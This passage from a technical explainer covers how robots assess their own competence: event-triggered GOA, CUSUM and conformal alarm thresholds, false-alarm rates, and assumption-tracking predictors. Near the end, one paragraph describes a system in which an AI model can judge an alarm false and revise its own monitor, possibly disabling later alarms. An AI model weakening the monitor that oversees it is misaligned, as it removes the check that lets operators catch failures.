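6. If MQA has fallen below *δ*, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state. It replaces the stored predictions with the new ones, recalculates GOA and reports the result. The loop then returns to step 4.

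The quick check is cheap because the expensive calculation has already produced the predictions it needs.

Replacing the predictions also resets the surprise. If a robot has fallen two metres behind, the new forecast starts from its actual position, so its next observation should look normal again. Without the new forecast, one lasting delay would set off the trigger at every check until the end of the task.

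The loop does not itself correct the world model. In the experiments, a separate process did this by adding a copy of each obstacle that the robot's sensors detected. If the sensors cannot detect the cause of a surprise, the new simulation repeats the same error from a new starting point. Suppose a route takes 40 seconds at normal speed and the target is 60 seconds, but the whole floor is covered in a film of oil that the sensors cannot detect. The oil halves the robot's speed, so the journey will take 80 seconds. If the trigger fires after 20 seconds, the robot has covered a quarter of the route, and the simulation predicts another 30 seconds at normal speed. The predicted total is 50 seconds, so the robot reports high confidence. However often the trigger fires, no reassessment will predict a late arrival until more than 40 seconds have passed, which is half the journey.

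The original version of the algorithm, in Conlon and colleagues' 2023 preprint, allowed a separate threshold for each monitored quantity, while the 2024 version has one threshold for all of them. Separate thresholds would let a designer make the robot more sensitive to an unexpected crater than to a small error in position, but the designer would have more settings to choose.

### Does MQA react to the right events?

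The researchers ran the 2024 experiments in the physics simulator and on a Clearpath Jackal, the small wheeled robot from the box demonstration. The robot followed a fixed series of waypoints and could not plan a new route, so that a change of plan could not cause a change in its confidence.

They compared three conditions, with 20 runs of each in simulation and 20 on the real robot. In the first, the path crossed a difficult area that the world model included. In the second, the world model lacked that area. In the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked the path. In simulation, the difficult area halved the robot's speed and added random variation to its movements, and the obstacle was a wall. In the real runs, the difficult area consisted of uneven sandbags and the obstacle was a large cardboard box. The researchers averaged MQA over each run.

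| Condition | Average MQA in simulation | Average MQA on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult area, included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difficult area, missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both settings, and every difference is statistically significant. The most informative comparison is between the top two rows, because the robot crossed the same ground in both conditions and only its world model differed. MQA therefore responded to the mismatch between forecast and reality, not to the rough ground itself.

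In simulation, leaving the difficult area out of the world model lowered average MQA by about 18 times the typical variation between runs. On the real robot, with sandbags as the difficult area, the drop was only 3.3 times that variation. The sandbags may have slowed the robot less than the simulated area did.

A run's average MQA also doesn't reliably show whether the trigger would fire, because the trigger acts on single readings. An average of 0.60 could come from a run in which MQA briefly fell to 0.01 and fired the trigger, or from one in which it stayed around 0.6 and never came close to firing it. The average also depends on how long the robot stands in front of a box, because a longer stop adds more low readings. These live runs tested only MQA, so they do not show whether reassessments would have happened at the right moments.

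### What a higher threshold buys

To test the whole algorithm, the researchers returned to the simulator and put both problems on one route. The robot reached the difficult area after about 20 seconds and the wall after about 40. It did not know about either in advance, but this time it had a sensor that could detect both within two metres and add them to the world model. The target was 60 seconds of driving. The researchers ran 20 simulations at each of seven thresholds: 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.

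The researchers also calculated GOA at every time step as a reference. This confidence started high, fell when the robot reached the difficult area and dropped almost to zero at the wall. At each step, they squared the difference between this value and the robot's most recent event-triggered report, then averaged the squares to get the error for the run.

As the threshold rose, error fell (correlation −0.75) and the robot spent a larger share of the task time on self-assessment (correlation 0.86). A higher threshold makes the trigger fire on milder surprises, so the reported confidence follows the constantly updated one more closely but takes more computing time. GOA took up almost all of that time.

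It was almost inevitable that raising the threshold would reduce error and make the robot reassess more often. At a threshold of 0, the trigger never fires, and the robot keeps its initial high confidence even when it is standing in front of a wall. At a threshold of 1, the trigger fires at practically every step, which turns ET-GOA into the procedure used as the standard.

The more useful finding for a designer is about how to balance the benefit of reassessing against the number of reassessments. The researchers concluded that a threshold close to zero gave a good balance. This makes sense for a route with two abrupt and serious changes, both of which should push MQA very low. The experiment did not include a slow decline, such as a battery gradually losing power, which might give quite different results.

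### Agreement is not accuracy

The researchers call the constantly updated GOA "ground truth", but it comes from the same world model as the event-triggered reports. The error score therefore measures how closely occasional reassessment matches constant reassessment. If the world model is wrong, both can be wrong and the error will still be zero. In the oil example above, the constantly updated reports would be just as overconfident as the event-triggered ones.

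The standard is also noisy, because each value comes from only ten simulated runs. Two assessments from the same position can differ by chance, so even a perfectly timed trigger would show some error.

To check whether the robot's confidence is accurate, researchers would have to let it finish many varied tasks and compare its reports with the results. If GOA used two outcome classes, this would be a simple calibration test, since about 80% of the runs in which the robot reported 0.8 should meet the target. With seconds as the unit, the comparison is harder because a GOA of 0.83 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

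The 2023 preprint comes closer to such a test, because Conlon and colleagues counted completed deliveries. The simulated delivery robot had to take cargo to any one of three goals. The researchers had trained its policies without craters or dust zones, so it had not learned to avoid them, and its main protection was to choose a safer goal. One version chose at random. Another calculated GOA for all three goals at the start and headed for the one with the highest confidence. The ET-GOA version did the same but could reassess on the way and switch goals. Each version attempted 100 deliveries in an environment that stayed the same and 100 in one where the obstacles changed at step 10 without the robot's knowledge.

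In the unchanging environment, the two self-assessing versions did equally well, and both completed more deliveries than the random one. When the obstacles changed, the ET-GOA version beat both others. Its confidence was therefore accurate enough to improve real choices between goals, which is stronger evidence of accuracy than agreement with another estimate.

That result does not show that the robot's confidence was accurate. To choose well, the robot only needed to rank three goals correctly, which it could do even if its confidence in all three was far too high. Its world model also used the same rules of movement as the simulated world and could be wrong only about where the obstacles were, whereas a real robot's model is wrong about friction, weight and much else. The experiment did not test reassessment at fixed intervals, so it shows the value of updating the estimate during the task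 but not the value of doing so on a trigger.

### Forty-six seconds beside a one-minute task

In the threshold experiment, the clock for the 60-second target stopped whenever the robot was running GOA. This made it easier to compare reports at the same point on the route, but it excluded GOA's main practical drawback, the delay. On a real mission, a robot that waits for one average assessment loses 46 of its 60 seconds. A robot that keeps driving gets an assessment based on where it was 46 seconds earlier, and may already have reached the hazard.

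In the ten live demonstrations, where a supervisor steered the robot around a cardboard box, assessment time did count. The target was 100 seconds for the whole task, and the threshold was 0.05, which the researchers chose based on earlier trials. Each run had the same start and goal but different waypoints. At the average assessment speed in the simulator, the two reassessments in each run would have taken 92 of the 100 seconds, yet the robot reported "very good confidence" after the second. Either the assessments ran much faster in the demonstrations, or the second report did not include the time already spent.

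The demonstration also made detection easy by using aids that a robot in a collapsed building would not have. Printed markers on the box let the robot identify the box's type and position with its camera, and a motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the robot's location.

A 46-second delay is negligible for a rover with hours to cross a plain. For shorter tasks, the designer can reduce the delay by using fewer simulated runs, a simpler simulator or more processors. If the ten runs took place one after another, each lasted under five seconds, so running them in parallel could cut the delay to about five seconds. Conlon and colleagues mention a master's thesis by McGinley that proposes approximating GOA and sampling the world model more selectively. They consider it an open question whether this would work on real robots in changing surroundings.

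### Limits that the researchers name, and later work

The researchers consider the dependence on a world model the most important limitation. Someone has to build the model, and Conlon and colleagues explain that a simple one is easy to develop and fast to run but may give inaccurate assessments, while a realistic one may be accurate but slow and difficult to build. The 46-second assessment shows how slow a realistic model can be, even in an almost empty room.

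Keeping the model up to date is also difficult. The robot has to recognise an obstacle before it can simulate it, and the researchers point out that detecting the obstacle's size is not enough. A cardboard box and a concrete block may be equally large, but a robot can drive over the box more easily. Laser scanners and radar may detect obstacles more reliably than a camera but miss this kind of difference. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could provide the information the sensors cannot. The robot would then also have to contact a person to ask what an object is, before it had any estimate of whether it needed help.

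They also left open which quantities to monitor and what threshold to use. Both choices may depend on the task, and a robot might adjust them as it goes, for instance when it approaches known obstacles. Their system had only two levels of autonomy, full robot control and full human control. A report of "fair" confidence might instead prompt the supervisor to watch more closely without taking over.

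The same group has since applied the method elsewhere. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon and colleagues (2025) extended GOA beyond slow ground robots to an uncrewed aircraft that relies on machine learning. They analysed how much computation it required and found that the assessments captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered most to its mission. In *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) took competence-aware robots to the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where crews rehearse Mars missions.

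In both 2023 and 2024, the group named a study with human participants as a next step. The project page *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study with 21 people that builds on both ET-GOA papers. Participants did other tasks nearby while working with a real ground robot, which predicted its competence before exploring an area and updated the prediction along the way. The researchers were testing whether the updates help people divide their attention between the robot and their own work. The page contains no results, only a note that more information will follow.

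## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed changes and delay

Every monitor that turns a running score into an alarm needs a threshold. A more sensitive threshold causes more false alarms, raised when nothing relevant has changed. A less sensitive one misses more changes and lengthens the detection delay, the time between a change and the resulting alarm. In ET-GOA, each false alarm also uses computation on an assessment that finds nothing new. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a computationally heavy monitor can itself delay detection.

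### How small error rates add up

Conlon and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 in their 2023 delivery simulations. At that threshold, a continuous quantity should cause a false alarm about once in twenty checks, even when the robot's world model is correct. The robot runs this risk for every quantity it monitors, at every check.

Suppose a robot monitors three coordinates with independent errors, and its world model is perfect. The chance that all three indices stay above 0.05 is 0.95³, or about 0.86, so each check has a 14% chance of a false alarm. That averages about 8.6 false alarms over 60 checks. If the robot checks once a second and each false alarm triggers a full assessment lasting 46 seconds, a minute of driving leads to more than six minutes of computing on average.

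To keep the chance of any false alarm in that minute to 5%, the designer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.0003. The trigger would then ignore deviations smaller than 3.6 standard deviations, up from 1.96.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the three coordinates always deviated together, they would amount to a single test, and the expected number of false alarms would fall to three. Errors also persist, so a robot slightly behind its forecast will probably still be behind a second later, and low readings cluster in time. This clustering does not change the average of 8.6 low readings per 60 checks, but some runs have dozens and many have none. ET-GOA should cut each cluster short, because it replaces the forecast after the first alarm.

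A designer can also prevent false alarms by widening the predictions, as the ET-GOA simulations did with their minimum spread of 1 m. Suppose the robot's true spread is only 0.25 m. At a threshold of 0.05, the trigger then fires only when the error exceeds 1.96 m, instead of 0.49 m. That is nearly eight times the true spread, so ordinary scatter will almost never cause a false alarm. But wider predictions also delay detection. If the robot stops dead while its forecast moves on at 0.5 m/s, the trigger fires after about four seconds instead of one. And if the robot drifts 1.5 m to one side and stays there, the trigger never fires, although in a corridor the robot might be scraping along the wall.

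### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single readings also takes no account of earlier ones. A reading one standard deviation from the prediction has a surprise index of 0.32, which is unremarkable. Sixty such readings in a row, all on the same side, would be extremely unlikely if the model were correct, but a single-step test evaluates each one separately. A worn motor or a soft tyre could cause this kind of small, lasting deviation.

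In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM. It works as follows:

1. Set a running sum *C* to 0.
2. At each check, measure the deviation *z* from the prediction in standard deviations, positive on one side and negative on the other.
3. Add *z* to the sum and subtract a fixed allowance *k*.
4. If the sum is now negative, set it back to 0.
5. If the sum has reached the alarm level *h*, raise an alarm and set the sum back to 0.

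As a formula, the update is

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *C*ₜ ≥ *h*

A second sum that uses −*z* detects deviations in the other direction. The surprise index cannot replace *z* because it has the same value whether the robot is ahead of its forecast or behind it.

With a steady deviation of 1, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, the cumulative sum grows by 0.5 at every check and triggers the alarm at step 10. A single-step limit of 1.96 would never trigger an alarm for this deviation. The cumulative test misses a steady deviation of 0.4, however, because it is smaller than the allowance and the sum stays at 0. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control in factories, recommends setting the allowance at half the shift that the designer wants to detect quickly.

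Because real readings are noisy, a single-step limit will eventually fire during a lasting shift, but it will also fire when nothing is wrong. A fair comparison has to account for both. The usual measure of false alarms is the average time to false alarm, which is the mean number of checks before an alarm when nothing has changed. For independent checks with a single-step limit, it equals 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm per check. The three coordinates above would give a false alarm about every seven checks.

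The textbook chapter compares a single-step limit of three standard deviations with a cumulative test that watches both directions, with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average checks to an alarm, single-step limit | Average checks to an alarm, cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
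| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative test produces fewer false alarms than the single-step limit and still detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The single-step limit is slightly quicker to detect a large, sudden shift, so engineers often run both. A robot could use a single-step limit for collisions and a cumulative test for wear.

At one check per second, 465 checks take less than eight minutes, so a one-hour mission would still have about eight false alarms. A higher alarm level makes false alarms much rarer, with a modest increase in detection delay. By a standard approximation, raising the level from 5 to 8 increases the average time to a false alarm to about 9,500 checks, or more than two and a half hours. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 checks to 16. These figures assume independent readings, so a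 robot whose errors persist from one second to the next will get false alarms sooner.

The chapter also describes a variant for restarts that starts the sum at half the alarm level. This cuts the average delay for the same shift from 10.4 checks to 6.4, and shortens the average time to a false alarm only slightly, from 465 checks to 430. It would suit a robot whose supervisor has just handed back control, when nobody yet knows whether the problem is solved.

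On a real robot, the designer can choose the alarm level from data without assuming independence. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, did this with a monitor that uses an off-road robot's camera to score how dangerous the ground ahead looks. At each of five test sites, they recorded two minutes of normal driving and looked for the lowest alarm level that would give no more than ten false alarms an hour. One false alarm in two minutes is equivalent to thirty an hour, so they needed a level that the sum never reached during the recording. The actual rates were between 7 and 13 an hour.

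The test drives contained 142 hazardous events. The cumulative test caught 85 of them, and a threshold on single frames caught 53 using the same danger score. The single-frame threshold was also less predictable, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 18 an hour across the sites. Kang and Seo explain that a real hazard raises the score weakly but for several seconds, while about 97% of normal frames fall below the allowance and add nothing to the sum.

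### Learning the threshold from successful runs

A cumulative sum needs a scale on which to measure deviations. Many scores from neural networks, such as how unfamiliar a camera image looks, have no natural scale, and nobody knows in advance whether a value of 7 is alarming. Conformal calibration finds the threshold by ranking past runs, so it works for any score. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use it for a failure detector, a component that scores during a run how likely the run is to fail. The simplest version has five steps:

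1. Fix the robot policy and the score, and collect *n* successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. For each run, keep only the highest score it reached.
3. Sort these peak scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error level *α*, calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) and round up to get a rank.
5. Use the peak score at that rank as the threshold. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds it.

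With 50 successful runs and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest peak score, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm at any time during the run is at most 5 in 51, or just under 10%.

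Keeping one peak per run avoids the problem of repeated testing. If a designer instead pooled all the readings from the 50 runs and chose a threshold that 10% of them exceed, a new run with 60 independent readings would almost certainly cross it. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied a related problem for software agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. They used conformal calibration to produce a short list of actions that should include the right one. Calibration on pooled steps missed its target in most settings, while calibration on the worst score from each route met the target in all of them.

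The method needs at least 9 runs for an error level of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the calculated rank is higher than the number of runs and no finite threshold satisfies the guarantee. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the minimum of 19 runs for a 5% level, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. A single odd run can therefore determine how sensitive the detector is.

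Feliren and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. Even with 50 runs, a particular robot's false-alarm rate can differ a good deal from that average. If the score is continuous and the threshold is set at the 46th peak, the robot's true rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 4% and 17%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

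Conformal calibration limits false alarms on successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. Even a detector that produced random numbers would meet the false-alarm guarantee, while flagging about 10% of both successful and failed runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing detection would also require failed runs for calibration. Failed runs are hard to collect because producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and no collection would cover every way of failing.

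The other limitation is the assumption that new runs resemble the old ones. The old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* notes that new environmental conditions, changes in operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can break this assumption after deployment. It recommends recalibrating robots that stay in service for a long time.

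Feliren and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters. When they drew the calibration and test routes from the same pool, the share of routes on which the list always contained the right action was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they tested in buildings missing from the calibration data, that share stayed above the target for only one of six combinations of agent and dataset. Similarly, Römer and colleagues found that false alarms exceeded the chosen level when the tests included unfamiliar situations, such as blocks of a different size. They suspected that the small number of calibration runs and the use of the same runs for training and calibration also contributed.

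This is a problem for event-triggered assessment because the robot most needs a reliable trigger after its surroundings have changed. A robot that copes well in a new building may still raise repeated false alarms there.

The error level remains a useful control even when it no longer matches the actual error rate. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it this way for a robot that asks an expert for guidance while it learns. A higher level makes the robot ask more often, although the actual rate of questions may not match the level. The same level can also work differently in different detectors. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compared two ways of scoring how a robot arm handles objects. One worked best at error levels of 5% to 15%, and the other became competitive only at 85% or more.

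### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If 5% of 1,000 runs fail, a detector that catches 90% of failures raises 45 real alarms and misses 5 failures. If it also flags 10% of the 950 good runs, it raises 95 false alarms, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are real.

The share depends heavily on how often the robot fails. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the failure rate.

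| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |

Researchers often test detectors on data with many failures, as in the last row, even though this may look unrealistic. The evaluation set in the surgical study contained 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, a failure rate of 80%. Such a set is sensible for measuring how many failures a detector catches, but it is of little use for estimating how often alarms would be real in an ordinary operating room.

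If 5% of runs fail, a detector that catches 90% of failures can flag at most 4.7% of good runs for half of its alarms to be real. A stricter threshold alone will rarely achieve this, because it also misses more failures. The designer would need a better score or a second check, such as the new assessment that ET-GOA runs after each alarm.

### Fixed, time-varying and mission-dependent thresholds

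The threshold from the five steps above is fixed for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a fixed threshold for each task. A fixed threshold is easy to explain and doesn't depend on when things happen, but it must be high enough to allow the highest score that normally occurs at any point in the run. *ReAP* (2026) notes that normal risk scores can differ between phases such as free movement, contact, grasping and placement. If normal scores reach 8 during grasping but only 2 during free movement, a fixed threshold of 8 will miss a score of 6 during free movement, which is three times the normal maximum for that phase.

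A time-varying threshold follows the normal course of the task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) calibrated one on successful runs of learned robot policies. *Foresight* (2026) gives a compact formula:

*δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *q* × *σ*ₜ

Here *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, and *σ*ₜ measures how much their scores vary at that time. To find *q*, the designer records the largest number of *σ*ₜ by which each calibration run's score rose above the average. These maxima replace the peak scores, and *q* is a high value in their ranking. Because each run again contributes only one number, the limit on false alarms can still apply to the whole run.

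This version needs more data. Rolland and colleagues use one part of the calibration runs to estimate the average curve and another to find the width. They also leave out the small correction for sample size, the "+ 1" in the five steps. They advise treating the nominal error level as a rough indication when there are only a few tens of runs.

A time-varying threshold also relies on successful runs having similar timing. If a robot grasps its object three seconds late, its score will be normal for grasping but will be compared with a threshold set for free movement. Römer and colleagues found that time-varying thresholds caused more false alarms when a robot completed parts of a task in a different order or at an uneven pace.

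They also tried a more sensitive threshold, which sets a separate limit for each moment and doesn't adjust for repeated testing. It caught many more failures than the two thresholds with a whole-run guarantee, and caught them earlier, but it raised more false alarms. It gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning for their own detector, though no type of threshold was best for every detector they tested. They concluded that the cautious thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

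Detection time can be misleading when used as the only measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a detector that flags every run immediately has an excellent detection time but no practical value.

The right balance also depends on the mission. Römer and colleagues contrast a robot that assists in surgery, where an early warning may justify extra false alarms, with one that moves goods in a warehouse. A misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous, and a person has to check every false alarm. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that watches software agents for repetitive behaviour and can be set for different uses. At a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, which suits automatic resets. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alarms were real, which suits alerts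 to a human operator. The 86.4% figure would be lower wherever failures were rarer than in the test data.

*RoboMATCH* (2026) lets an AI model choose the thresholds for each operation according to its risk and the physical units involved. The model can also decide that an alarm was false, revise the monitor and continue. This removes a lot of manual tuning, but the thresholds have no statistical guarantee, and if the model wrongly dismisses an alarm, its revision to the monitor could also disable the next one.

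When a mission has explicit requirements, a designer can derive the alarm from them. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) derives one for a patrol robot that must revisit every part of an area before its information about that part becomes too old. The monitor warns when the mission leaves an invariant set, a range of conditions within which the robot can keep meeting the requirement. Waiting until the permitted limit would be too late to prevent a violation. In one run the robot loitered and neglected two parts of the area, and the warning came well before either reached its limit. The monitor gave no false alerts, though the researchers ran only three trials of each configuration.

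An alarm must also leave time for a response, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating a required response and a deadline for every condition that a robot monitors. Suppose a robot will reach a hazard 60 seconds after the first sign of it. If a full assessment takes 46 seconds and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to react, only 4 seconds remain for detection. At one check per second, the cumulative test from the table takes about 10 seconds on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Checking four times as often would cut this to under 3 seconds, but the average time to false alarm would fall from nearly eight minutes to less than two. Readings taken closer together are more strongly correlated, so the real gain would be smaller. In this case the designer would do better to speed up the assessment.

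## Watching assumptions and machine health, and checking the self-check

A robot can reassess itself much faster if it does not have to simulate the rest of the task. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use records of past runs instead. A robot's software assumes, for example, that the camera image is sharp and that the wheels turn at the expected speed. Their robot tracks which of its assumptions hold, finds similar situations in past runs, and predicts the outcome from what happened next.

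### Assumption-alignment tracking

The designer starts by listing the assumptions behind each part of the software. In the main example, a simulated blue robot has to reach a red charger in a maze that it sees through an overhead camera. The mapping program assumes that nothing else in the maze is blue or red. The route planner assumes that nothing moves except the robot, and the controller assumes that the robot goes straight when told to.

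The designer then writes two kinds of checker. An alignment checker tests one assumption. A progress checker measures how the task is going, for instance by the robot's average speed so far, and is meant to catch problems that the list of assumptions leaves out. During a run, the method works as follows:

1. The robot collects the scores from all the checkers. It smooths each alignment score by adding 0.3 times the old value to 0.7 times the latest one, so a single bad reading fades within a few steps.
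2. The planner estimates the remaining time as if every assumption held.
3. The robot finds the past moments with the most similar scores. Each has a time factor, which is the time the robot actually still needed divided by the planner's estimate at that moment.
4. For each match, the robot multiplies the present estimate by the time factor and adds the time already used.
5. The probability of success is the share of matches that finish within the limit, with closer matches counting for more.

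Suppose the robot has used 60 of its 150 seconds. The remaining route has five straight segments and would take 25 seconds at top speed. The planner in the maze study adds four seconds per segment for turning and multiplies the driving time by 1.2, so its estimate is 4 × 5 + 1.2 × 25 = 50 more seconds. The table shows five invented matches.

| Match | Weight | Time factor | Predicted total time | Within 150 s? |
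| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 1.1 | 115 s | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 1.3 | 125 s | yes |
| C | 0.20 | 1.6 | 140 s | yes |
| D | 0.15 | 2.0 | 160 s | no |
| E | 0.10 | 2.4 | 180 s | no |

The probability of success is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. If the camera image becomes noisy, the closest matches will come from past runs with a noisy camera. If all of those have time factors of 1.9 or more, the probability drops to zero.

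Looking up past runs takes little enough computation that the robot can do it at every step, so this estimate does not need a trigger. The robot still needs a threshold for deciding when to involve a person. The estimate, unlike GOA, is an ordinary probability, which researchers can compare with how often the robot succeeds.

### How well it predicted success

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In each of four mazes, they ran 41 simulations with different amounts of camera noise, image distortion, wheel drift and speed error. They trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two. The more violated assumptions the checkers detected per second, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

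The second task used a grid world where the robot's built-in model was partly wrong. The predictor learned from runs where at most one component of the model was wrong and was tested on runs where two were. In the third task, a real robot arm had five minutes to arrange nine blocks on a table. The arm did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera settings in 20 of each.

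In all three tasks, the predictor distinguished well between successes and failures by halfway through the time limit. It did so much earlier in the maze and arm tasks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene from the start. The grid robot sensed only its immediate surroundings and had to move before it could find out what was wrong. Early in the maze and arm tasks, alignment checkers were far more useful than progress checkers.

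The researchers also made six runs in which conditions changed partway through. These are too few to measure error rates, but they show how the two kinds of checker fail:

- **A noisy camera.** When the maze robot's camera became noisy after a minute, the alignment checkers lowered the predicted chance of success at once. The progress checkers took much longer, because the robot had done well until then.
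- **A damaged wheel.** The maze robot began driving in circles. The checkers registered the violations, but the damage was more severe than any in the training runs, and the robot went on predicting success for a long time.
- **Extra walls.** A checker detected new walls in the grid world after one step. The prediction fell for only two steps, because the robot was still approaching its goal. From step 29 it hit walls frequently, but no alignment checker covered that, and the alignment-only prediction did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions lowered its prediction much sooner.
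- **A moving block.** For the first minute, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, and the training data contained nothing similar, so the alignment checkers still predicted success. The progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

Using both kinds of checker gave the most dependable results, though the combined prediction reacted more slowly to the noisy camera than the alignment checkers alone. Overlapping checkers also help prevent false alarms. In one normal run with the arm, a slight change in the light set off the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table, but other checkers confirmed that all the blocks were visible, and the robot correctly kept predicting success.

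The main drawback of self-assessment is how much of the designer's time it takes. In the maze study, the software that drove the robot took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Some of that work may be unnecessary, since the sensor checkers alone distinguished successes from failures well in these tests. But the disturbances were mostly camera and wheel problems, so a robot that faces other faults may need different checkers.

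### Assessing the assessment

The damaged-wheel run shows why a robot might also need to judge its own prediction. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, call the original prediction the first-level assessment. They add a second-level assessment, which estimates the probability that the first is correct. It uses four quantities:

- how far the present checker scores are from their closest matches in past runs
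- how certain the first-level prediction is
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- how much of the task the robot has completed

The first quantity directly addresses the damaged-wheel problem, because a large distance means the robot has little relevant experience. But the researchers did not repeat that run with the second-level assessment. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on data from the maze and the robot arm.

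The researchers measured AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted event happened. Because the second level needs its own training data, they also tested a first-level predictor that received the same extra data.

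| Assessment | AUC, maze | Calibration error, maze | AUC, arm | Calibration error, arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First level with the extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The increase in AUC for the arm, from 0.774 to 0.948, does not mean that its predictions improved, because the two figures measure different things. The first measures how well the robot separates successful runs from failed ones, and the second how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. For example, if a weather forecaster is wrong every Monday and right on other days, anyone can tell which forecasts to distrust, but knowing this does not make the forecasts more accurate.

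The lower calibration error is useful, but in the maze a simpler method, Platt calibration, also reduced the error to 0.7%. Platt calibration adjusts the first-level probabilities along a fitted S-shaped curve. The 13,844 samples for the arm also contain less independent data than they seem to. They are moments from the earlier experiments, which had only 60 runs under steady conditions, and neighbouring moments in a run are very similar.

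Adding a third level of self-assessment would improve the robot's estimate of success only if it brought in new information. The second level already produces a revised estimate. Suppose the first level predicts success with a probability of 0.8, and the second gives that prediction a 30% chance of being correct. The task can only succeed or fail, so the robot's revised chance of success is 30%. A third level would revise that same number again.

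Each extra level also uses data that could improve the levels below. In the maze, giving the extra data to the first level raised its AUC to 0.985, though its calibration remained worse than the second level's. If no checker detects a fault, the scores look normal and have very close matches, so the second level will probably miss the mistake too. There is therefore little reason to go beyond two levels. An independent source of information, such as another sensor or a person's observation, is likely to help more. Cao and colleagues did not test a third level or determine how best to combine the first two.

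### Robot vitals and robot health

A designer without a large collection of past runs can monitor the machine's condition directly. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, took the idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score that shows how ill a patient is. Their version for wheeled robots reads five signals:

- how quickly the robot is approaching its goal
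- sudden vertical jolts
- whether the position calculated from the wheels is drifting away from other position estimates, as happens when the wheels spin on the spot
- how long the robot has been almost stationary or above its maximum speed
- the amount of noise in the laser scanner's readings

A formula converts each signal into a "probability of suffering", where suffering means a serious loss of performance. For a robot that has been stationary for *t* seconds, it is

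P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (*t* − 2.5)))

This gives about 0.10 after 1 second, 0.50 after 2.5 seconds, and 0.90 after 4 seconds. The researchers chose the constants from preliminary trials with a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot. A different robot would need different constants. The values are therefore closer to danger scores than to measured probabilities.

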